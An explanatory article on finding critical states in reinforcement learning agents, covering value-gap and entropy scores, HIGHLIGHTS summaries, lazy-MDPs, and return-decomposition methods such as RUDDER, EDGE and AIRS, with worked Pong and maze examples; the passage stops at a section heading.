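# Critical states of reinforcement learning agents: how they are found, and how explanations, attacks and repairs use them

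## What is a critical state in the behaviour of a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by letting it try actions and rewarding the results. The agent might play a video game, steer a simulated car or control a robot arm. At each time step it observes its situation, picks an action, receives a reward (often zero) and moves to a new situation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the aim as learning behaviour that collects the most reward over the long run, not just at the next step. A critical state is a situation in which the choice of action makes a large difference to this long-run reward. An agent may make hundreds of choices in one run of its task, and researchers, mostly since 2018, have tried to find and use the few that determine the outcome.

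### The agent and its values

A *state* is the situation the agent is in. A *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The policy is usually a neural network, which people can't read like a list of instructions, so they need other ways to find out what it does. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, and the *return* is the total reward the agent collects in it. Many researchers discount the return by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1, so that early rewards count for more. The *target agent* is the trained agent that somebody wants to explain, attack or repair.

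*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) gives the standard definitions of two further quantities. The *state value*, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. V(s) is therefore the average of the action values in s, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each action under its policy.

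A state is critical when the agent's choice of action there greatly affects its expected return. This happens when one action has a much higher value, Q(s, a), than the rest. If Q(s, a) is about the same for every action, the choice makes little difference. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, describe critical states as those where the choice of action "changes the potential of success and failure dramatically".

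### The paddle and the ball

In the video game Pong, a ball bounces between two paddles, and whoever misses it loses the point. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2018) uses a version in which an episode is a single point. The agent can move its paddle up, move it down or leave it still, and the return is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Without discounting, an action value of 0.6 means that the agent wins 80 per cent of the time after taking that action, since 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

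While the ball flies away, the three actions have almost the same value. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains that the paddle can't alter the ball's flight and the opponent is focused on the ball, so the agent may as well move at random for a few time steps. Just before contact, a wrong move probably loses the point. But if the paddle moves at random for the ball's whole trip, it may end up too far away to get back, so random moves that are harmless individually can together cause a miss.

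People seem to consider a state critical only when there is almost no time left to act. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, showed 72 participants six Pong positions and asked in which of them a particular action was critical. The participants agreed on only two, both with no time to spare for the paddle. Spielberg and Azaria used a broader definition, counting every state in which the ball was moving towards the agent as fully critical. This crude measure was good enough for their purpose, which was to speed up training. Their agent reached the level of its computer opponent about twice as fast as one trained without the measure.

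The number of critical states depends on the task and on how the agent was trained. In *Lazy-MDPs*, Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022) trained agents on Atari video games and penalised them slightly for every action they chose themselves. Whenever an agent declined to choose, it took a random action instead. In Gravitar, the agents scored almost as much as an ordinary agent while choosing fewer than 10 per cent of their actions. In Zaxxon, they reached 80 per cent of an ordinary agent's score while choosing fewer than 30 per cent.

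Fewer decisions could be replaced in policies that had already been trained. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) replaced some of the decisions of trained agents with a simple default, without retraining the agents. To keep 90 per cent of the original performance, the trained policy still had to act at 54 per cent of steps in Breakout and 93 per cent in Space Invaders. These percentages are partly due to the method's ranking of states by importance, and a better ranking might have needed fewer steps. Training probably also contributed, because Jacq's agents had learned to cope with random moves between their own, while Pouget's had not.

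Agents built on language models show a similar skew. *CARL* (2025) resampled such an agent's action at one state at a time and measured how much the final reward varied. The reward hardly varied for over half the states and varied a lot for around a tenth.

### Marks on a picture and marks on a timeline

Much of the research on explaining these agents is about features rather than critical states. A feature-level explanation marks the parts of one observation that influenced one action, for instance with a heat map over a frame of the game. A step-level explanation marks the time steps that mattered to the return. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) makes this distinction but uses the term "state-level" for explanations that mark steps.

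In Pong, a heat map might highlight the ball and the agent's paddle, which would help explain why the agent moved up. But it might highlight them just as brightly while the ball was travelling towards the opponent, when moving up made no difference. A step-level explanation would leave that frame unmarked, but it wouldn't show what in the picture the agent was reacting to. Methods for finding critical states produce step-level explanations, so they have the same limitation.

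### Important in general, or decisive this time?

A *critical state* is a state in which the agent's choice of action matters in general. It is easily confused with a *critical time step*, which is a moment in one particular episode when the agent's action did much to decide the result.

In one point that the agent lost, the ball came in high early in the rally, and the agent could reach it only by moving up. It moved up, as it does every time it meets that position. Twenty steps later the ball came back at a steep angle. The agent moved down when it should have moved up, and the ball went past it a few steps later.

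The early save happened in a critical state by any measure, since moving up was worth, say, 0.6 and either alternative −1. But the save did not contribute to the defeat, which came from the wrong move against the steep ball. The last frames, which a spectator would probably pick out, did not affect the outcome either, because the ball was out of reach and every action was worth −1.

Pouget and colleagues found a hint of the same thing in real agents on CartPole, a task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They ranked the states by importance for a good agent, then compared its actions with those of a poor agent whose training they had stopped early. The two agents agreed on 80 per cent of actions in the top tenth of states, against about 64 per cent over all states, so they differed mostly in states that ranked lower. This was a preliminary experiment on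 one simple task, but it is a reason to doubt that a list of critical states is also a list of faults.

Judging which steps mattered in a particular episode requires looking at what the agent actually did. *Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) scores a decision by how much the expected reward differs between the agent's action and a randomly chosen one. Applying that idea to the lost rally gives the early save a score of about +1.07, which is 0.6 minus the average of the three action values. If the values against the steep ball were 0.5 for up, −0.5 for staying and −1 for down, the wrong move, down, would score about −0.67. Both steps mattered, but in opposite directions, and Cheng and colleagues concede that StateMask may miss such cases because good and bad steps in one episode can offset each other's effect on the final result.

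Even the general question depends on the agent's policy as well as the task. Since Q(s, a) assumes that the agent follows its own policy afterwards, a clumsy agent and a skilled one can have different critical states in the same game. In an example from *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), an agent walks nine steps to a key, picks it up, walks nine more to a door and opens it. Picking up the key is critical, but for the imperfect policy in the experiment, an earlier state was critical as well. A language model was used to identify the critical state in each of 1,000 recorded runs. It picked out only the key, because it did not use the information it was given about the policy. *Critical-State RL* (2026) defines a state as critical only relative to a policy and a reference policy.

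### Compared with what?

An action matters only in comparison with another action the agent could have taken. Researchers have mainly compared it with a random action, the worst available action, or a default action such as staying still. The table makes all three comparisons using invented action values for three Pong positions. "Random" means the average value of the three actions.

| Position | Up | Stay | Down | Best minus random | Best minus worst | Best minus "stay" |
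|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: paddle in place, any movement misses | −1 | 0.6 | −1 | 1.07 | 1.6 | 0 |
| B: ball arriving high, paddle should move up | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.73 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| C: ball at the paddle's top edge, only moving down misses | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1 | 0.53 | 1.6 | 0 |

The same action values rank the positions differently depending on which action the best one is compared with. The order is A, B, C if the comparison is with a random action. A and C tie for first and B comes last if it is with the worst action. Only B matters if it is with staying still.

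Huang and colleagues compare the best action with acting randomly, which requires no knowledge of the task. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare the best action with the worst. Their example is a driver deciding whether to leave a highway, where missing the exit can mean a long delay. They acknowledge that when many actions are available, the worst may be one that no agent would ever consider. Pouget and colleagues let the user pick a default, such as repeating the previous action, and this choice affects which states count as important. If the default in CartPole were "move right", states with the pole leaning left would become more important than their mirror images, because moving right would tip the pole over.

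Whether a state is critical can depend on which actions are counted. Huang and colleagues treat a car on a highway with no other vehicles nearby as being in a non-critical state, since it can speed up, slow down or turn slightly without consequence. Spielberg and Azaria consider a similar empty, straight road, but point out that a sudden turn of the wheel could put the car into a wall, which would make the state critical. They suggest giving more weight to plausible actions, perhaps by looking at how the agent currently behaves. That seems sensible for a car that never swerves, and if the car occasionally does, the empty road would rightly rank as more critical.

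The effect also appears in experiments. Jacq and colleagues tried several comparisons in a small maze where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure. Comparing the best action with a random default singled out the key, the doorways and the treasure. Comparing it with the worst action mostly picked out states close to the reward, whether or not anything important happened there. Comparing it with the second-best action marked the whole best route evenly.

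Pouget and colleagues found that a trained Pong agent could keep 90 per cent of its performance while following its policy at only 42 per cent of steps, if it repeated its last action at the others. If the default was a random action instead, it had to follow its policy at 96 per cent of steps. In the shooting game Phoenix, the figure was 97 per cent when the default was to repeat the last action and 71 per cent when it was a random action. They report that the choice of default made little difference in most games and doesn't change their conclusions. That is fair for their main claim, that an agent can often do without many of its decisions, but an estimate of how many decisions matter in a single game can depend heavily on the default.

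### Why one ranking has several users

The same ranking can serve people with different aims, because each has limited time or few chances to act. To save time for people studying an agent, Amir and Amir cut fifty simulated games of Ms. Pac-Man down to five clips. An attacker may have only a few chances to interfere and does best to use them where a wrong action does the most harm. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses critical states to guide the training of an adversary. A developer looking for faults would rather retrain the agent from the moments that decided its episodes than from the start of every episode. Cheng and colleagues used StateMask for all three purposes. But these users are looking for somewhat different states. In the lost rally, the attacker would target the early save, where the agent has never yet made a mistake, while the developer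 needs the move against the steep ball.

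## How do an agent's own preferences and value estimates reveal its critical states?

Many reinforcement learning methods train a network to estimate action values. Anyone with access to that network can rank states without further training by scoring each state on how far apart the estimates for its available actions are. Methods that do this differ mainly in which two numbers they subtract. If the agent has only a policy, its action probabilities give a rougher score, since a strong preference for one action may mean that the others are worse.

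### A formula borrowed from teaching

The simplest score is the best action value minus the worst:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, used I(s) to decide when one agent should advise another. A teacher agent that has mastered a game watches a student agent learn it, and can suggest an action only a fixed number of times. In importance advising, the teacher computes I(s) in each state the student reaches and gives advice if the score is above a threshold and budget remains. In Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze while four ghosts chase them, the score peaked periodically over an episode, so it made sense to save advice for the peaks.

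Torrey and Taylor took the formula from Clouse, who had used it as a rough measure of a learner's confidence. Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive teaching strategies for agent training*, date Clouse's work to 1996. Torrey and Taylor applied the formula to the fully trained teacher's estimates instead of the student's half-learned ones, and argue that this makes it a better guide to how much the state matters.

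They also saw that a teacher can waste advice in an important state if the student was already going to choose the right action. In another of their schemes, the student announces its action first, and the teacher steps in only if the state is important and the action is wrong. A developer looking for faults also needs to know whether the action is wrong, which the value gap doesn't show.

### Cutting fifty games down to five clips

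Amir and Amir reused the formula to choose what to show people. Their HIGHLIGHTS algorithm assembles a short video summary of an agent while the agent plays simulated games. With the settings they used for Ms. Pac-Man, it works like this:

1. The agent plays with its usual policy, and a rolling buffer keeps the latest 40 states and the actions taken in them.
2. At each step, the algorithm computes I(s) from the agent's own action values.
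3. The state goes into the summary if the summary has fewer than five clips, or if the state's score is higher than the lowest score already there. In the second case, the lowest-scoring clip drops out.
4. The game continues for ten more steps, and the algorithm then copies the buffer. The clip therefore shows 29 states before the important one, the state itself and the ten that follow.
5. For 50 steps after choosing a state, the algorithm considers no others, which prevents overlapping clips.
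6. After 50 games, the five remaining clips are the summary.

The surrounding states are there because a viewer learns very little from a single frame. Amir and Amir compare seeing one frame to watching a self-driving car for one second.

Working in a single pass saves time and memory, but it makes the summary depend on the order in which states arrive. Suppose a ghost approaches and the score rises for 30 steps. The algorithm selects the first state that scores above the current minimum, then skips the higher-scoring states that follow because of the 50-step pause. The clip runs for only ten steps after the selected state, so it may end before the most critical moment. This problem should ease as the minimum rises over the 50 games, because a state must then be closer to the peak to be included. Amir and Amir mention that the algorithm could also run on stored games, where finding the peaks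 would be easy.

A summary chosen by importance alone can also become repetitive. In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) give the example of a search-and-rescue robot whose summary might repeatedly show it avoiding collapses, when the operator would also like to see what it does in a fire. They suggest that a summary could account for how likely each state is to occur, or focus on states where two agents would act differently.

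Amir and Amir's own remedy is a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which changes the third step. The algorithm finds the state in the summary most similar to the new one, for instance by measuring the distance between their lists of features. If the new state scores higher than that state, it replaces it.

Suppose the summary holds four narrow escapes from ghosts, with scores between 270 and 300, and one clip of the agent reaching a power pellet, with a score of 150. Then a fifth escape scores 200. HIGHLIGHTS would drop the power pellet clip to make room for it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would compare it with the most similar escape, which has a higher score, and leave the summary unchanged. To use HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, somebody must define what makes two states similar, which is easy for Ms. Pac-Man agents that describe each state with seven hand-made features but harder for an agent that sees only pixels.

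### Two states that change places

Huang and colleagues subtract the average action value instead of the worst. With |A| standing for the number of actions, a state is critical if

max_a Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ_a Q(s, a) > t

where t is a threshold that the user sets. This may look like a small change, but it can reverse a ranking. Take two states with five actions each:

| State | Action values | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
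|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In state A, four actions are equally good and one is disastrous, while in state B, one action is right and the rest are mediocre. If criticality is the value of the best action minus that of the worst, A ranks as more critical. If it is the best value minus the average, B does.

Someone who can force the agent to take its worst action should interfere in state A, where that action loses 1 rather than 0.5. Someone who can only make the agent act at random should choose state B, where a random action loses 0.4 on average. In A it loses only 0.2 on average, because four times out of five it does no harm. Best minus average therefore suits a user worried about random faults, while best minus worst suits one worried about a deliberate opponent.

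The number of actions also matters. If A had 200 actions and still only one of them was disastrous, best minus average would fall to 0.005, while best minus worst would stay at 1. Huang and colleagues' simulated car could steer by any amount within a range, which they divided into 200 equal steps to compute the average. Neighbouring steering commands probably have similar effects, so a dangerous turn would cover many of those steps and lower the average more than a single disastrous action would.

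Huang and colleagues chose which states to show people by running each driving policy for 10,000 time steps and keeping the 10 per cent of states with the highest scores. They sorted these 1,000 states into ten clusters using k-means++, a standard method for grouping similar items, and displayed the highest-scoring state from each. They measured similarity by comparing the outputs of the policy network's last hidden layer, so two scenes counted as alike if the network represented them similarly.

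That means no one has to define similarity by hand. But if the network had never learned to tell an empty crossing from one with a pedestrian on it, the two could end up in the same cluster, and the viewer would see only one of them. Because the procedure takes a fixed 10 per cent, it also always produces ten "critical" states, even for a task in which no choice matters much.

### When randomness is informative

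Huang and colleagues' other definition uses only the policy. The entropy of a policy in a state,

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s),

measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Under this definition, a state is critical if the entropy is below a threshold.

Low entropy suggests that a state is critical only if training gave the agent a reason to act randomly in other states. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only the return. If moving up is worth 0.501 and moving down 0.500, the agent has no reason to ever move down, so its entropy can be zero, just as it would be if moving down were fatal. Huang and colleagues point out that such training can produce almost deterministic policies that seem to treat every state as critical.

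They therefore used soft actor-critic, a training method that adds a bonus for entropy at every step. The agent maximises the expected value of

Σ_t γ^t [r_t + α H(π(·|s_t))]

where r_t is the reward at step t and α sets the size of the bonus. Acting at random now pays wherever it costs less return than the bonus is worth. The agent becomes precise only where precision is worth more, and these are the states that low entropy picks out.

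However, the entropy ranking can change with the size of the bonus, α, which the developer chooses before training. Under this objective, the ideal policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q includes future bonuses. If the numbers for A and B are these Q-values and α is 0.25, the entropy is 1.41 in A and 1.14 in B (using natural logarithms), so B ranks as more critical, as it does with best minus average. If α is 1, the entropies are 1.56 and 1.59, and A ranks first, because the policy now takes mediocre actions more often and mainly avoids the disastrous one.

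Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable than entropy in practice, even with agents trained in this way, because a policy can learn to collect the bonus without acting at random. They mention action clipping, where the simulator cuts any command outside the permitted range back to the limit. If the car has to turn hard left, the policy can spread its probability over many commands beyond the limit. Its entropy is then high, even though all of these commands produce the same turn.

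### Putting a price on control

Jacq and colleagues built the comparison into the task itself, by charging the agent a penalty, η, for every action it doesn't leave to a default policy. They call the result a lazy-MDP (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task). The score of a state, which they call the lazy-gap, is

G(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − Σ_a π̄(a|s) Q(s, a)

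where π̄ is the default policy. The second term is the average value of what the default would do. Deferring gets the agent that average for free, and taking control gets it the best value minus η. The agent should therefore take control exactly when G(s) is greater than η. This gives the threshold a meaning that t lacks in Huang and colleagues' formula, since it is the price of a decision in units of return.

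If the default policy picks actions uniformly at random, the lazy-gap has the same formula as best minus average, but its action values assume that the agent will keep incurring penalties and deferring to the default in future. This probably explains why, in the maze with a key, a door and a treasure, the lazy-gap marked the key while best minus worst mostly marked states near the treasure.

In a maze where the treasure is worth 1 and γ is 0.99, one step in the wrong direction delays an ordinary agent that will always walk straight to its goal by two steps. The delay lowers its return by about 0.02 when the treasure is one step away and about 0.007 when it is 100 steps away. The loss is this small however important the key is, because the agent turns round and picks the key up. A lazy agent that misses the key may wander off at random or have to give up reward to walk back, so missing the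 key lowers its return much more.

The penalty determines how many states count as critical. Jacq and colleagues derive an upper limit above which the agent never takes control and a lower limit below which it always does. In the maze, when the penalty η was raised from 0.008 to 0.05, the agent took control only in states leading from one room to the next and in those around the treasure. In the Atari game Bowling, the agent took control while aiming and deferred once the ball was rolling, when its actions could no longer affect the throw.

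The lazy-gap depends just as much on the default policy. In the Rivers and Bridges test, the agent had to cross three rivers, with a penalty of 100 for falling in and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The default policy was perfect on land and random on the bridges, and the lazy-gap was zero everywhere except on the bridges. Choosing the right direction on land mattered too, but the default already did it. The lazy-gap therefore shows where an agent can improve on a particular default. Unless that default is a sensible stand-in for not deciding, those states are not the same as the states where decisions matter.

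Jacq and colleagues argue that when the default policy is random, states where the agent defers to it are probably unimportant. To identify important states, they propose a default that mixes random actions with optimal ones. If the agent still accepts a penalty to take control from a policy that is often right, a mistake in that state must be serious.

Their approach has a drawback for explaining an existing agent, because the lazy agent is trained separately under a penalty and its choices may not match the target agent's. One could apply the formula to the target agent's action values, but these don't include the penalties and deferrals that made the key stand out.

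### Where the estimates fall short

A value gap is a reliable sign of a critical state only if the agent's value estimates are accurate. Amir and Amir suspected that summaries of their less trained Ms. Pac-Man agents were less useful because those agents' action values were less accurate. An agent that has not learned that ghosts are dangerous will have a small value gap next to one, so its summary will omit the scene. A less trained agent can also flag states that are not critical. Huang and colleagues compared a driving policy trained for 10,000 iterations with one trained for 3,000, and two of the states displayed for the less trained policy were not really critical.

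Such mistakes help a person decide whether to trust the agent, because they are evidence of what it has failed to learn, but they are just errors to someone who wants to know where the task is dangerous. Amir and Amir suggest combining the scores of several agents to reduce these errors.

Some training methods don't learn action values, only a policy, or a policy and the state value V(s). Huang and colleagues note that one can then try each action for one step in a simulator and look up the value of the state it leads to. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) worked with agents trained by PPO, a widely used method that normally learns V(s) rather than Q(s, a). They divided continuous states into discrete cells, which adds another source of error, and then filled in a table of action values from the network's estimates.

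Their results also show that a large value gap can be a misleading sign of good play. They collected episodes from throughout training, scored each by its average best-minus-worst gap and looked at the top five. In LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, all five ran to the limit of 1,000 steps, with an average return of 117. When they multiplied each gap by a measure of how close the agent was to its goal, the top five averaged a return of 207 and took 319 steps. Weighting the gap by how decisive the policy was, based on its entropy, helped little (a return of 121 and 871 steps). In Acrobot, a simpler task, the choice of formula made almost no difference.

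This is weaker evidence against the value gap than Clifford F and colleagues suggest. They wanted to find the best episodes, and their measure of closeness to the goal is an estimate of future return, so it favours successful episodes. A lander that hovers in danger for 1,000 steps may well pass through many critical states. Still, people who are shown the episodes with the largest gaps are not necessarily seeing the agent at its best.

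Value gaps also tend to be small and to change slowly. If an agent makes many decisions per second, one wrong action has little effect, and the agent can correct it at the next step. The action values in a state are then close together, and their differences may be smaller than the errors in the estimates. Neighbouring states also get similar scores, so a high score usually marks a stretch of the episode instead of a single step. The 50-step pause in HIGHLIGHTS prevents such a stretch from filling the whole summary, as does the clustering used by Huang and colleagues.

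One way round this is to consider a longer disturbance. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the true criticality of a state as the expected drop in reward if the agent takes n random actions in a row. The earlier *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes measuring this by running the simulation with the random actions, calculating the drop in reward over a much longer period, and repeating until the average is precise enough. This is too slow to do at every step of a running system, so both papers use proxy scores that are faster to compute and check them against the measured drop. The 2023 paper reports that the relationship between the proxy scores and the measured drop is often noisy.

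A noisy score can still be useful. The researchers convert it into a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent can take before the risk of losing more than a chosen amount reaches 5 per cent. For an agent playing the Atari game Beamrider, the 5 per cent of decisions with the smallest margins contained 47 per cent of its losses. A supervisor who watched only those decisions could in principle prevent almost half the losses, if they always knew the right action and took it in time.

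Even perfect action values would not explain an individual result, because they are averages over everything that might happen next. In the Pac-Man games, the ghosts chase the player 80 per cent of the time and otherwise move at random. An agent next to a ghost can choose the best action and lose because the ghost happened to turn towards it, or choose the worst and escape, and the state has the same value gap in both cases.

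## How can the result of an episode be traced back to single steps?

To find out why an agent lost a particular game, a developer can start from the recording of that game. Several methods collect many of the agent's episodes along with their returns, train a model to predict the return from the sequence of states and actions, and then use the model to estimate how much each step mattered to its prediction. The recordings already show who won, so the prediction is useful only for identifying important steps. The model can distinguish wins from losses only by using steps that differ between them, which makes those steps candidates for what decided the game.

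The method needs only recordings, so it works on an agent whose owner won't share its networks and on one that never learned action values. But the model gets no information about actions the agent never took. The early save in the lost rally came in a critical state, but the agent always moves the paddle up in that state, so no recording shows what happens if the paddle stays still. Unless the model can generalise from similar positions in which the agent failed, there is no basis for marking that step.

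### Sharing out the return

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, used the recipe to train agents, not to explain them. Agents learn slowly when the reward arrives only at the end of an episode, so RUDDER pays it out along the way, at the steps that changed the agent's prospects. It uses an LSTM, a network that takes in a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of what came before. At every step t, the LSTM predicts the final return, g_t. The credit for the step is the change in that prediction:

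c_t = g_t − g_{t−1}

Suppose the prediction starts at 0 and runs 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.7 over four steps, and the agent then wins, for a return of 1. The credits are 0.1, 0, 0.6 and 0. They add up to the last prediction, 0.7, and RUDDER adds the missing 0.3 as a correction at the end so the total equals the true return.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, when the only reward comes at the end, the ideal credit for a step is on average the difference between two consecutive action values, Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}). They also prove that dividing the return among the steps in this way never changes which policy is best, even if the credits are wrong. Wrong credits therefore slow training but don't misdirect it in the end. When the credits are used to explain an episode, however, wrong credits make the explanation wrong.

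One difficulty is called explaining away. The last state of an episode often contains a record of everything important that happened earlier, as a scoreboard does. A model can then predict the return from the last state alone and give no credit to the steps that produced it. To discourage this, RUDDER's LSTM receives the differences between consecutive steps. In Atari games, these are the pixel changes from one frame to the next, although the LSTM also receives the current frame.

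Prediction errors cause another problem, since any fluctuation they produce gives credit to a step where nothing happened. An LSTM is less prone to this than a network that evaluates each step separately, because its memory, and therefore its prediction, tends to stay the same until something worth storing occurs. Arjona-Medina and colleagues still list spurious rewards among RUDDER's limitations, along with difficulty with very long sequences. In Atari games, they split episodes into chunks of 500 frames.

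The RUDDER paper compares a standard training method with and without RUDDER on 52 Atari games. Learning was faster on average with RUDDER in 32 games and without it in the other 20. In Bowling, RUDDER moved the reward from the end of the episode to the actions that steered the ball into the pins.

Later methods mostly drop the step-by-step prediction. As *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) recounts, one line of work trains a network to give every state and action its own reward, r(s, a), so that these rewards add up to the return. The network minimises the average of

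(R − Σ_t r(s_t, a_t))²

where R is the return of a recorded episode. An even simpler scheme gives every step an equal share of the return. That scheme can speed up training too, although it contains no information about which steps in an episode mattered. Success in training is therefore weak evidence that a method finds critical time steps.

Two methods from 2025 also aim to speed up training. *Likelihood Reward Redistribution* (Xiao and Jiao, 2025) estimates a mean and a standard deviation for each step's reward. To fit these, it subtracts the estimated rewards of all the other steps from the return and checks how well the remainder matches the step's own distribution. The loss is lowest when the standard deviation equals the size of the error, so a large standard deviation indicates that the credit given to that step is unreliable. With every standard deviation fixed at 1 and no random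 noise, the method reduces to the squared error above.

*Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) trains a transformer to predict the return and turns its attention weights, which control how much it uses each earlier step, into rewards. These rewards need not add up to the return, even approximately.

### How EDGE predicts a result

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) designed *EDGE* to explain the result of an episode. They put the readable part of the model last, so that its weights produce the prediction directly. They decided against applying a standard explanation tool to an ordinary recurrent network after training, because such tools are approximations and add errors of their own. They also decided against attention, because its weights act on the input, and a further network then processes the weighted input in ways that the weights may not reflect. The same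 objection applies to rewards taken from a transformer's attention.

A recurrent encoder takes in the state and action at each step and produces a short list of numbers, h_t, that summarises the episode so far. A small network then turns the final summary into another list, e, that describes the whole episode.

Next comes a Gaussian process, a way of estimating an unknown function from examples without deciding in advance that it is, say, a straight line. It relies on the assumption that similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. More exactly, before seeing any data, it treats the function's values at any set of inputs as jointly normally distributed. A formula called the kernel sets the covariance of each pair of values, which determines how much knowing one says about the other. EDGE uses a common kernel:

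k(x, x′) = exp(−½ (x − x′)ᵀ Θ (x − x′))

Θ is a learned scaling. If it leaves distances unchanged, the kernel is 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 for inputs at distance 1 and 0.01 for inputs at distance 3. Data about one step therefore mainly affect the estimates for similar steps.

Two steps can be alike in themselves or because they belong to similar episodes, and EDGE adds the two kinds of similarity:

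k = α_t² k_t(h, h′) + α_e² k_e(e, e′)

where α_t and α_e are learned. Suppose both squares are 0.5 and two steps are a distance of 1 apart. If they come from the same episode, their similarity is 0.5 × 0.61 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.80. If they come from episodes that are 2 apart, it falls to 0.5 × 0.61 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.37. Guo and colleagues included the second term because episodes by the same agent tend to fall into groups, which a model that treats each episode separately would miss.

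The Gaussian process gives each step one number, f_t. The last part of EDGE is a linear regression on these numbers:

y = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + … + w_T f_T + noise

The weights w_1 to w_T are the importances of the steps. For games that end in a win or a loss, the model has one set of weights for each outcome and converts the two weighted sums into probabilities. According to the supplement to *EDGE*, training also penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them towards zero and makes the ranking easier to read.

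### Making it affordable

An exact Gaussian process computes a covariance for every pair of inputs. For Pong, Guo and colleagues collected 21,500 training episodes and padded them to 200 steps each, which makes 4.3 million inputs. The covariance matrix would have about 18 trillion entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of inputs.

EDGE avoids this with inducing points, a small set of artificial inputs that stand in for the data. The model learns where to place them and what the function's values there are likely to be, then estimates the function's value at any real step from that step's similarity to these points. EDGE used 100 points for Pong and 600 for each of two games with simulated robots, so the largest table to invert is 600 by 600.

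Even then, Guo and colleagues can't compute the exact probability of the recorded results under the model, so they maximise a lower bound on it. The bound rises as predictions become more accurate and falls as the estimated values at the inducing points move away from the Gaussian process's prior. Using this bound lets them train all the parts together on small batches of episodes. The Gaussian process gives the uncertainty of its values, but the weights are single estimates with no margin of error.

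### One ranking for every episode

EDGE's weights are constant across episodes, so w_150 always multiplies whatever happened at step 150. If the agent loses one game through a mistake at step 60 and another through a mistake at step 150, both games get the same ranking of step numbers. This ranking is informative only if each step number means roughly the same thing in every episode. That is plausible when games start alike and the agent always plays the same way, but it also depends on how padding aligns shorter episodes.

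Guo and colleagues call this a global explanation and offer two ways to explain a single episode. The first takes the steps with the largest weights and adds any others in that episode that the kernel marks as similar. The second replaces the constant weights with the output of a small network that processes the episode. This version predicted test results about as well as the one with constant weights. Both were correct 99.9 per cent of the time in Pong, and in Kick-And-Defend, a penalty shoot-out between simulated robots, the network version was correct 98.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.7 per cent for constant weights.

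A further weakness, visible in the formulas, is that the model could predict the result of an episode from an amount that all its steps share. The episode part of the kernel depends only on e, so it adds the same amount to every f_t in an episode, and the final summary behind e covers the whole game, including how it ended. If the model relied on this amount alone, only the sum of the weights would matter, and their distribution over the steps would be arbitrary. Explaining away is possible here too, because each h_t summarises everything up to step t, so the model can credit a late step for the effect of an early one.

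### Weights for each episode

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *AIRS*, wanted to debug individual runs of agents used in computer security, where a ranking shared by all episodes is of little help. They start from a plain linear model, which compresses each state to one number and multiplies it by a fixed weight. It ignores the order of events, loses information in the compression and has the same weights for every episode. AIRS fixes these faults with three networks. A recurrent network turns the states into summaries x_i that take account of what came before, a second network, g, compresses each summary to a number, and a third, θ, computes its weight:

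r = Σ_i θ(x_i) g(x_i) + b

The importance of a step is the absolute value of θ(x_i). Because θ depends on the summary, step 60 can rank first in one episode and step 150 in another. AIRS is also simpler to train than EDGE because it has no Gaussian process.

This flexibility has a cost. Doubling θ and halving g at some step leaves the prediction unchanged but doubles the step's importance, so accurate predictions don't settle what the importances are. Two nearly identical episodes could also get very different rankings. Yu and colleagues want the weights of similar episodes to differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between the episodes. They enforce this with a penalty on

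‖∇f(X) − θ(X)ᵀ J_g(X)‖

where X is the sequence of summaries, ∇f is the rate at which the prediction changes with it and J_g is the same for g. By the product rule, the prediction can change because g changes or because θ changes. Subtracting the first effect leaves the second, so the penalty is small when the weights stay almost constant under small changes to the episode. It also discourages arbitrary trade-offs between θ and g that vary from one state to the next, though not a common factor applied everywhere.

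Finally, AIRS computes how strongly the state at each step number correlates with the return across episodes, and ignores the steps with the lowest correlations. Yu and colleagues reason that such states appear in most episodes whatever the result. This removes uninformative steps, but it again judges steps by their number and may discard a step that decided only a few unusual games.

On a driving simulator, training AIRS and using it to explain 500 episodes took about 13 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes to compute HIGHLIGHTS's value gaps for 500 episodes.

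### Working from video alone

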